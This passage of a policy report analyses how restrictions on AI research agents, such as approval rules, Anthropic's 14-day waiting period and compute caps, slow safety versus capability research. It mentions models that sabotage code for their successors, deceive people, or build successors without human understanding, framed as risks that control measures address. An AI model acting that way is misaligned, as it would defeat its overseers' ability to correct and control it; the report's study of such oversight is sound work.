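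For now, agents probably contribute least to the conceptual work that is hardest to check, so a strict review requirement loses little of their help. The loss will grow as agents improve. If an agent could write a good safety case in an afternoon but experts needed a month to check it, the company would still have to wait a month before relying on it. The company could shorten the wait by giving agents the scored tasks and moving the researchers who did them into review, provided those researchers have the expertise to judge a safety case.

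## Has the difference been measured, and how could it be?

Measuring the tilt directly would require putting the same restriction on capability tasks and safety tasks and comparing how much work each lost. The two large measurements published in November 2026, by METR and OpenAI, instead show how much agents help with research under whatever restrictions are already in force. They give a rough idea of how much capability research a company could lose by restricting its agents, and a company could adapt some of their methods to measure the tilt itself.

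### METR's study inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change came from AI. They mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is in line with the doubling described earlier, most of which METR credits to AI. The doubling applies only to well-specified tasks. Infobae reports that it may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

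METR's published findings cover capability and include no separate figure for safety research. If a restriction had halved Anthropic's safety research in those months, the index could have stayed the same.

Anthropic may have the data for a crude comparison. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what the company provided, which includes internal surveys of how much AI helps each team. But outsiders can't separate out the safety teams' data because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the redacted material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

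The study's timing is also of little help. Anthropic tightened several restrictions between July and October 2026, which might have caused a dip in the index. But The Indian Express lists only three unreleased models that finished training in those months, too few to reveal the effect of a pause that lasted a few weeks.

### OpenAI's figures by type of work

OpenAI found a much smaller acceleration. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). The two indexes use different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. If agents caused the whole difference, losing them would slow capability progress by about 15%, compared with the 40% that METR's estimates imply for Anthropic. Nobody can do the same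 calculation for safety research, because it has no comparable index.

OpenAI also measured how often its agents finish a task by themselves. It puts the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The rate for building training and evaluation environments was 29%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These categories describe the activity, not its purpose. An evaluation environment might test whether a model can attack a power grid or whether it writes better code than the previous model.

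OpenAI divides some of its evidence by team, but not into safety and capability research. In interviews about two recent models, safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas, while some pretraining researchers said they had worked out ideas together with an agent. Post-training is mostly capability research, so the first group mixes the two kinds.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A company could easily adapt the second question by asking safety and pretraining teams how much computing power they would give up to have a particular restriction lifted. The answers would be guesses, but they would be in the same unit for both kinds of research.

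Comparing output before and after a restriction would be less reliable. OpenAI's documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers. The growth picked up after the July incident, at about the same time as OpenAI tightened its restrictions. Safety output could therefore have risen even if the restrictions made each project much slower.

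### Metrics that would separate safety from capability

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Four of them could be used to compare safety research with capability research.

| Metric | What a company would compare | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores on safety tasks and on capability tasks | Most existing tests cover software engineering, and agents take them alone |
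| Trials of people, agents and mixed teams | How much AI adds on each kind of task | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on the choice of tasks |
| Staff surveys | Reported speed-ups in safety and pretraining teams | Answers are subjective, and people may leave out tasks they no longer do |
| Number and performance of researchers | Changes in each team over time | Hiring plans also change, and performance is hard to measure |

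Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies start with the tests and surveys, which are the most straightforward. The trials would take much more effort.

Two of the other metrics could help fill in the slowdown formula. Time-tracking software would show how many hours researchers spend directing agents and reviewing their work. The permission list mentioned in the first section would show which of the agents' actions have to wait for a person. A company would still have to time the waits, because practice may differ from the written rules.

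All 14 metrics track automation and its effects, so none of them directly measures how much a restriction slows research. To measure that, a company would have to collect the same figures with and without the restriction, preferably choosing at random who works under it.

### An experiment with matched tasks

METR thinks a controlled comparison of the same researchers working with and without AI would be hard to organise but extremely informative, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Comparing researchers with and without a restriction on their agents should be somewhat easier, because nobody has to give the agents up.

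METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025), would be a good starting point for measuring the difference. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens while they worked.

To measure the tilt, a company would collect tasks from its capability and safety teams in the same way and match them in pairs. The two tasks in a pair should need about the same time without the restriction, rely on agents to the same extent and use similar amounts of computing power. Two groups would then do each task separately, one with the restriction and one without it, since a group that had already solved the task would be faster the second time. Each group would work until its result met a standard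 fixed in advance. For each task, the slowdown is

T = time with the restriction / time without it

and for each pair, the tilt is

R = T for the capability task / T for the safety task

If R is above 1, the restriction favours safety research, and if it is below 1, it favours capability research.

Running a group without the restriction is a problem if the company doesn't trust its newest model. For both groups, the company could use an older model that it trusts and let the agents work on copies of its systems. The older model would probably do less of the work, so the experiment might understate how much the restriction delays research done with the newest model.

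The numbers in this table are invented. They show what three pairs might look like under a rule that requires approval to access the newest model's weights and the main cluster.

| Type of work | Capability task, hours without → with | T | Safety task, hours without → with | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 20 → 24 | 1.2 | 20 → 26 | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| Work on the newest model's weights | 40 → 60 | 1.5 | 40 → 80 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
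| Job on the main cluster | 30 → 60 | 2.0 | 30 → 36 | 1.2 | 1.67 |

The geometric mean of the three ratios is about 1.05, so the rule seems to favour safety research very slightly overall. (An ordinary average would be misleading, because an R of 2 and an R of 0.5 should cancel out.) But the rule clearly favours capability research in one pair and safety research in another, and these differences would be far more useful than the mean for designing the rule.

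Three pairs would also be far too few. Suppose differences between groups typically change the time a task takes by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. R depends on four such times. With 16 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the average R would be a factor of about 1.5 either way, so the experiment could detect only a large tilt. With 100 pairs, the margin would be a factor of about 1.17, but the company would have to pay for 400 runs. The experiment would be much cheaper with tasks that agents can do almost alone, though these may not be typical of either kind of research.

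### When the tasks match too well

Poorly matched tasks could bias the experiment. For example, if the safety tasks need more approvals than safety research usually does, the experiment will overestimate the harm to safety research. Having people from both fields match the tasks before anyone knows the results would reduce this risk.

An experiment that pairs each safety task with a very similar capability task has a different problem. Much of the argument that control measures slow safety and capability research unequally is that the two kinds of researchers do different work and need different access, and close pairing removes part of that difference.

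The invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose small experiments make up 70% of the company's capability research, work on the weights 20% and jobs on the main cluster 10%. Capability research then takes 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.34 times as long. If the shares for safety research are 50%, 40% and 10%, it takes 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.57 times as long. R for the whole company is 1.34 / 1.57 = 0.85, so the rule favours capability research even though the matched pairs gave an R of 1.05.

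Both figures are worth having. The matched figure shows how the rule affects similar work, and the company-wide figure shows how it affects the balance of research. To get the company-wide figure, the company needs a record of how its teams spend their time, and someone has to decide which projects count as safety research.

### Quality, speed and scale

The experiment measures the time needed to reach a standard, so it works only if reviewers can tell when a result has reached it, which is often harder in safety research. Suppose a restriction makes a safety task take 1.2 times as long and also makes a quarter of the results wrong, when none were wrong before. If reviewers notice the errors and the group starts again each time, the task takes 1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6 times as long on average. If they don't notice, the measured figure is still 1.2, which greatly understates how much the restriction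 hinders the work.

Using auditing games as the safety tasks would avoid this problem, but they can't stand in for open-ended research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest rechecking AI-generated work later to count its defects, which could catch some errors that reviewers missed. They also warn that defects in a scientific paper may be found only long after publication, and that reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect.

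Counting output is not a good way around this. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa still thinks the increase implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Counting code would also miss most of an alignment theorist's work.

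The company also can't rely on asking researchers how much a restriction slowed them. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic in May, criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. If a survey is the only option, METR advises asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the researchers. Recording times in an experiment avoids most of this problem, but people may still work differently because they resent a rule. A company could hide part of the treatment by making everyone request approval and varying only how long the answer takes.

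Volunteers can also bias the results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that when METR repeated its trial with newer models, some developers declined to take part or held back some of their tasks. The true gain from AI was therefore probably larger than the data showed. Researchers could easily hold back urgent work that a restriction would delay. If capability teams held back more of it than safety teams, the experiment would understate how much the restriction slows capability research and make the restriction look worse for safety than it is.

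Some delays appear only when a whole company follows the rule. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per request. The reviewer can keep up with ten requests an hour in a small experiment, but with 20 an hour would end an eight-hour day with more than five hours of reviews left to do. iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026 more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, so a queue like this is quite plausible.

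Small tests can also be a poor measure of the value of the research that a restriction delays. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of computing power and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much. Researchers could have learned little from a small capability task about how much a delay to that work would slow progress.

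To measure the effect at full scale, a company could introduce a new rule team by team in random order and compare the teams already under it with those still waiting. The 2026 pauses are only rough evidence because the work that stopped depended on incidents and wasn't chosen at random. A company can hardly leave half its teams unrestricted just after an incident, but it can later relax the rule team by team in random order. A restriction on the main cluster may still have to change for everyone at once, and the jobs it affects are too large and too few to make a good sample.

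## Can a new model be reserved for safety research first?

A waiting period favours safety research on purpose, whereas the restrictions described so far mostly favour one kind of research by accident. For some time after training a new model, a company may use it for safety research but not for capability research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on 30 November 2026, which is probably the clearest example now in force of a restriction designed to favour safety research.

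### From a month's head start to a 14-day rule

An earlier form of the idea appeared in the EA Forum post that rated ten areas of research. Its author suggested giving safety researchers the first use of new models to help safety research keep up. For example, a company could apply a new model to safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The author didn't say how a company would keep the two kinds of work apart.

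Other people arrived at similar rules because they wanted to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project has discussed allowing only AIs that finished training at least nine months ago to do or assist AI research. That idea partly inspired the proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 11 November. Under the proposal, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could then use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

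Anthropic's rule covers each new model that is more capable than the models before it. For the first 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei presents the rule as a way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to improve the next generation of models, rather than as a head start for safety research. Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some self-improvement is routine, such as using models to make the calculations on a company's chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build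 its own successor, without people taking part or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it. A waiting period sets a limit somewhere between these extremes. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, when a model has significantly greater capabilities. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

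Anthropic's rule lets safety researchers study the new model and use it as an assistant. Under annawang's basic rule, they can test it but can't use it to help with their other projects. Safety and capability research then both lose the new model's help, so most of safety research's advantage disappears.

In other ways annawang's LessWrong proposal is more precise. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, which leaves open what researchers may do with a nearly finished version. Annawang's rule covers every version that a developer saves during training, although the developer may keep training it. The rule applies to a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid it by taking many small steps. Annawang decided against the stricter option of also stopping the next round of training, because developers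 would have an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate during the delay, ready for use all at once.

### What capability research loses

Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days and reserves each one for safety research for the first 14 days. Capability researchers keep using the previous model until day 15, when they switch to the new one. Safety researchers therefore have sole use of the newest model for 14 of every 90 days, or about 16% of the time. If the company reserved each model for 60 days, the figure would be about 67%.

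Capability research loses much less than these shares suggest, because it keeps the help of the previous model. Suppose capability research goes *p* times as fast with the previous model as with no AI at all, and *n* times as fast with the new one. In a wait of *w* days, researchers get through *w·p* days' worth of unaided work instead of *w·n*. Making up the difference at the new model's pace takes

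delay per model = w × (1 − p/n)

days. If *p* is 2 and *n* is 2.4, a 14-day wait costs 14 × (1 − 2/2.4), or about 2.3 days. A 14-day ban on all AI help would cost 8.2 days, about three and a half times as much. The table uses the same invented speeds.

| Wait | Time with sole use of the newest model | Capability research lost per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 2.3 days |
| 30 days | 33% | 5 days |
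| 60 days | 67% | 10 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 15 days |

With a 90-day wait, capability research is always exactly one model behind, but it loses only a sixth of its progress because the previous model is nearly as useful. The loss would be greater if each new model were a bigger improvement on the last, and smaller in a field limited by compute.

In practice, the 14-day rule may slow capability research even less than this. A company normally tests a new model before giving it to all its researchers, so capability researchers would have to wait during those days anyway. If the tests take ten days, a 14-day wait adds only four. Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times, so some delay of this kind happens without the rule. Because researchers know how long the wait will be, they can also do the work that suits the older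 model first and leave the hardest problems until day 15.

### How much later would powerful AI arrive?

Each model that arrives late also starts contributing late, so the small losses add up. Two groups have estimated the total, both using the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Lifland's estimates cover two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best humans at AI research, which would fully automate that research. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

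Gould and Bostock (2026) give the other set in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They measure the delay to superintelligence (ASI), which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
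| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The rows probably differ mostly because their milestones differ. A later milestone leaves time for more models, and each brings another wait. Progress is also faster by then, so a two-week-old model is further behind the newest one. A 14-day wait can therefore add up to a delay of 28 or 37 days, even though research never stops.

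Lengthening the wait lengthens the delay by a somewhat smaller factor. In Gould and Bostock's results, a wait 4.3 times as long causes a delay only 3.4 times as long. A likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress, which leaves an older model less out of date.

The estimates have the same source, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are also medians from wide distributions, so the gap between four weeks and 37 days may reflect little more than the choice of milestone. Lifland also makes assumptions that favour a large effect. The longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. For the 14-day estimate, Lifland assumes that the wait stays in place throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. A wait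 at one company also would not delay the milestone much if an unrestricted rival got there first.

These delays are short compared with the uncertainty about when the milestones will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Nobody could therefore tell from the date alone whether the rule had delayed the milestone by two weeks.

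### What could safety research do with two weeks?

All these figures measure only the delay to capability research. Sole use of a new model does not necessarily speed up safety research, because without the rule safety researchers could have started using the model on the same day, alongside capability researchers. Unless something else changes, safety projects take as long as before, and safety research's relative advantage comes entirely from slowing capability research.

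In the 90-day example, this tilt is small. The imaginary company from the first section finishes 20 safety projects in the time it takes to finish 100 capability projects. A 14-day wait raises the number of safety projects to about 20.5, and a 60-day wait raises it to 22.5. Another control measure that made safety projects take 3% longer would cancel the effect of the 14-day wait.

Safety research would gain more if the company also gave it the chips that capability agents would have used to run the new model. But during the wait, those agents will be running the previous model, which also needs chips. When OpenAI confined Astra, other models similarly took up most of the computing power this freed. Capability researchers also have little reason to help with safety for two weeks, because they can continue their own work with a slightly worse assistant. So the company would probably have to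 reserve the extra resources for safety research.

Even then, two weeks would help only with some kinds of work. Anthropic's automated researchers spent at most 48 hours on each run against an alignment failure, so a team could do seven such runs in a row during the wait. It would need the benchmarks, code and reviewers ready on the first day, since a week of setup would use half the time. Two weeks would be too short for a safety argument that experts needed a month to check. Reserving the new model also helps only if it is better than its predecessor at the task, which is probably true more often for scored experiments than for choosing which research to do.

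The wait may be more valuable for research on the new model than for research done with its help. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a similar argument by Bostrom about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of work. He expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers have a real AGI to study and test, and then to run into diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving fast until the system exists and then pausing for perhaps weeks or months before using it. Anthropic's rule instead delays many models for a short time each, but the argument could apply to each of them on a smaller scale.

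Whether 14 days is enough depends on how quickly the returns diminish. For example, if researchers learn half of what they can from a new model in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and so on, a 14-day wait would cover 75% of the learning. If each halving takes 30 days instead, 14 days would cover only 28%, and reaching 75% would take 60 days. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for any model. It probably differs a lot between a standard test of hacking skill and a study of why the model deceives people.

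The wait also gives testers a chance to discover that a model sabotages code before it writes any for its successor. Without the wait, the company would have to search through everything the model had contributed once the sabotage was found. A count of finished safety projects would not include this benefit, which comes from the wait's role as a control measure. But annawang expects the benefit to become harder to obtain, because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that appear when many agents work together, when a task is very long, or when a model remembers earlier work. A wait of fixed length would therefore catch a smaller share of the problems as models improve.

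The delay can also help safety research more than its length suggests. If full automation of AI research arrives two weeks later, safety researchers have two more weeks with models that are nearly capable of it. If those models make safety research five times as fast, researchers could do the equivalent of ten weeks of unaided work in that time. If slow checking limits the speedup to 1.5 times, they could do three weeks' work. Even ten weeks is small compared with what some of the rule's critics think is necessary.

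### Is 14 days too short?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates the most that the rule could achieve by assuming that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happens during the waits. The rule would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic. The second certainly is, because capability research continues during the wait. With the invented speeds used above, the rule would cause a delay of only 14 days in total over six generations.

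Gould and Bostock judge the proposal by Amodei's own standard. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that the 60-day wait would delay those capabilities by about four months, and Anthropic's current rule by about five weeks. If each day of waiting continued to cause about two days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. The wait would probably need to be somewhat longer, since longer waits are less effective per day.

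Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and he thinks people need more time. The 14-day rule would add little. By Lifland's estimate, it would delay the full automation of AI research beyond 2027 only if that would otherwise have happened in the second half of December.

Lifland is friendlier to the idea. The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods and calls the 14-day rule's effect non-negligible, but it recommends a wait longer than 60 to 90 days. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If Lifland is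 right, a wait of a few months is far from enough by itself. But if a few specific problems remain and researchers can solve them quickly once they have the right model, a short wait at the right moment could help a lot.

The best argument for a short wait is that it has more effect as progress gets faster. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. The delay matters little when a new model takes 90 days to produce. But if automated research could produce a better model every week, each model could, without a wait, begin work on its successor the day it was finished. With a 14-day wait, the newest model available for capability research would always be two generations old, so no model could immediately build the next. This works only if the company applies the rule to every small improvement.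 If it applied the rule only to major releases, the models it produced between them could still build their successors immediately.

Unlike the six-week postponement of pretraining, the wait also recurs with every model, and Lifland points out that this gives Anthropic practice. The company has to decide when a model is finished, keep capability teams off it and still give safety teams quick access. It would be better to discover the difficulties now, when a mistake causes a delay of a few days, than during a much faster takeoff. Outsiders will learn less from the experiment if nobody publishes a record of it. Tech Trenches also points out that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check which jobs use the new model.

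Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to have Anthropic adopt the longer wait without assurance that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. But at ten days lost per model, as in the table, a 60-day wait would put Anthropic a month behind after three models, a considerable commercial disadvantage in such a close race. A law would remove much of this disadvantage by slowing all the companies.

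An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which are six to seven months behind according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). The 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland estimates for the second milestone would use up at least half of that lead if Chinese companies lost no time themselves. They would probably lose some, because they learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to follow if American models arrived later. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that restricting the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That leaves enough time for a wait of 60 to 90 days but not for the many years that Lifland wants, which is why Lifland thinks the United States will probably need an agreement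 with China.

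## Can permissions and computing power be set by the kind of task?

A waiting period favours safety research for a limited time after each new model. A company could also favour it permanently by limiting what agents may do. Such a limit works if it restricts something that capability research needs and safety research can mostly do without. Given how the two kinds of research differ, a company could try three measures: capping the size of the jobs an agent may launch, giving agents access only to the weights of small models, and providing ready-made environments where agents may run safety experiments without asking permission.

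### Three limits on what agents may do

The job-size ceiling resembles a limit proposed for whole companies. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, suggests a hard cap on a company's total computing power for research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on any single training run as a backstop. Applying a similar limit on single runs to an agent is an inference. The rule on small models is also an inference, based on evidence that many safety experiments don't need a large model.

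The third idea builds on *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which imagines the US government running AI development itself. The paper recommends that the project's safety teams list in advance the research agendas and experimental protocols they will pursue with automated researchers, and that a board approve the plan. Turning such a list into ready-made environments goes beyond that recommendation and is this report's inference, as are the entries in the table.

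| Rule | Capability work it slows | Capability work it misses | Safety work it slows | Safety work it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-size ceiling | Large training runs, tests of new methods on large models | Timing chip code, small-model experiments, most scaffolding | Retraining a large model to study its misbehaviour | Small-model interpretability, short alignment training, theory |
| Weights of small models only | Post-training the newest model, compressing it to run more cheaply | Scaffolding, data generation, most work on training efficiency | Interpretability and internal detectors for the newest model | Toy-model interpretability, most dangerous-capability tests, theory |
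| Approved safety environments, with approval needed elsewhere | Most agent work on experiments | Work that needs no approval anyway | New kinds of experiment, investigations of incidents, tests on the open internet | Scored alignment tasks, auditing games, standard tests |

A limit on the size of jobs an agent can launch easily separates very small jobs from very large ones. Each training job in the study of ten alignment failures used one chip for about half an hour, while a pretraining run on 20,000 chips for 90 days uses about 43 million chip-hours. A limit of 1,000 chip-hours would stop an agent from launching the pretraining run without affecting the study's jobs. But it would hardly slow that run, because a person can launch it and has to do so only once.

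The ceiling matters more when an agent tests a promising method on larger and larger models. If it runs 20 six-hour tests in a row and waits three hours for somebody to launch each one, the work takes 1.5 times as long. Safety experiments of the same size would be delayed as much, but there are probably fewer of them, so the ceiling seems likely to favour safety research slightly. The ceiling on each job would need a matching limit on each project, since a thousand small jobs can use as much computing power as one large job. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's $18,000 project on weak supervisors would fit within a limit of 10,000 chip-hours, and so would plenty of capability projects.

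Limiting agents to the weights of small models could easily slow safety research more than capability research, even though it appears to favour safety. As with a ban on all weights, interpretability would lose more than agent scaffolding, training efficiency and data generation, which are the capability areas AI can speed up most, according to the forecast of ten areas. Post-training is the only capability area that the rule would clearly slow more than safety research.

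A company could improve this rule by giving agents an interface that lets them read a model's activations and temporarily switch off parts of the model, but not copy or retrain it. Agents could then resume much of their interpretability work, while the interface would help little with post-training. The company should also define "small" by what a model can do, because next year's small model may be as capable as today's large one.

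Approved environments speed up safety research, unlike the other two rules, which slow capability research. The study of ten alignment failures, with its small open models, tested benchmarks and separate evaluator, could serve as a template. Approving the environment once would save most of the 800 hours people would need to check each method's code separately.

In the first section's example, a restriction made the agents' work take 1.5 times as long, so the capability project took 1.4 times as long and the safety project 1.25 times. Suppose the safety team can move 60% of its agents' work into an approved environment that adds no delay. Then *k* falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the safety project takes 1.1 times as long. The company finishes about 25 safety projects for every 100 capability projects, compared with 22 under the uniform restriction and 20 with none.

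Safety researchers could drift towards whatever work the environments support. Scored tasks on small models would be quick to run, while anyone with an unfamiliar idea would still have to wait. A company could limit this by promising fast decisions on new environments, though that would take time from the same reviewers. Someone also has to decide which experiments belong in the environments, since a method that makes a model more truthful may also make it a better product.

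### Six rules for a whole company

Rules on computing power apply to a company's chips no matter who uses them, so they affect research by people as well as by agents. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares six rules for slowing a leading AI company, most of them based on proposals by the AI Futures Project. One rule restricts which models the company may use, and another limits risk directly.

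In Gan's scenario, a company normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At a given level of AI capability, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power. The table uses Gan's formulas to show how each rule would change the pace of both kinds of research, where 1 is the normal pace.

| Rule | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning | What an inspector must observe |
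|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors: minimum shares for customers and safety | 0.39, if it keeps 7.7% of compute | 1.62, if safety gets 25% | How the company classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 0 | 0.5 | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 0 | 2.16 | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research |
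| Older models only for capability research | Below 1, depending on the models' age | 1 | Which model capability research uses |
| Safety floor, taken from customers | 1 | 1.62, if safety gets 25% | Same as for compute floors |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | As slow as the ceiling requires | Between 1 and 2.16 | The risk itself, as judged by outsiders |

Slowing capability research and speeding up safety research are different effects, as the two pauses show most clearly. Both pauses stop capability research completely. In the first, the company gives everything to customers, and in 12 months it learns as much about safety as it normally would in six. In the second, it moves its research chips to safety and learns as much in 12 months as it normally would in 26. The safety floor speeds up safety research without affecting capability research.

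Slowing down without learning anything can be harmful, because it adds months of exposure to dangerous models. Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed. If safety research turns out to be useless, compute floors raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, whereas a safety floor would leave it unchanged and only customers would be worse off.

### Diminishing returns on freed computing power

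The figures for safety learning come from a formula that Gan calls the learning multiplier:

y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / s₀)

Here *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and *s₀* is its starting share of 0.05. The first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no computing power of its own, such as what a company learns from studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share, so it has diminishing returns.

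Moving all the capability compute to safety raises *s* from 0.05 to 0.55, or 11 times as much. The square root of 11 is about 3.32, so *y* is 0.5 + 1.66 = 2.16. Giving safety research every chip, including those that serve customers, raises *s* to 20 times its starting value but *y* only to 0.5 + 2.24 = 2.74. The last 45% of the company's computing power adds 0.58, less than three times what the first extra 5% adds.

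The 0.5 and the square root are assumptions in a scenario, not measurements, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, labels them as assumed. The result depends heavily on them. If the second half of learning grew in proportion to computing power, the multiplier at a share of 0.55 would be 6 instead of 2.16, and if it grew with the fourth root, the multiplier would be only 1.4. The formula also gives the pace relative to normal, and nobody has measured how much danger a normal month of safety research removes.

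Under Gan's assumptions, the importance of the two effects of moving chips from capability research to safety research depends on how many the company moves. The last column is the pace of safety learning divided by the pace of capability research.

| Safety share | Capability share | Safety learning | Capability research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.21 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
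| 25% | 30% | 1.62 | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| 45% | 10% | 2.00 | 0.45 | 4.47 |

Moving the first 5% of the company's compute speeds up safety learning by 21% and slows capability research by only 5%. Between the third and fourth rows, safety learning speeds up by another 24%, while capability research loses more than two-fifths of its remaining speed. A company that mainly wants more safety research can get much of the benefit from a small transfer, since a large one mostly slows capability research.

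Safety researchers may not be able to use a larger share of computing power, since the forecast of ten areas rated most safety work as limited more by labour than by computing power. Approved environments might help more, because they save researchers' time.

### The case for capping capability compute

The AI Futures Project has moved towards a simple cap. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* listed several options, including minimum shares of computing power of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. It described a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as ideal but harder to carry out well. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capability research get no more than 15% of a company's computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check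 the figures. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of very fast AI-driven progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

The main argument for a cap is that an auditor can check it by counting chips, whereas deciding whether a model is safe enough requires judgement, which leaves room for pressure from companies and abuse by governments. A cap also applies equally to every leading company. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic auditing method would not withstand a determined effort to evade it, but argue on the proposal's website that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

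Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that a cap can start immediately. Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover replies that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving towards a cliff and braking at the edge.

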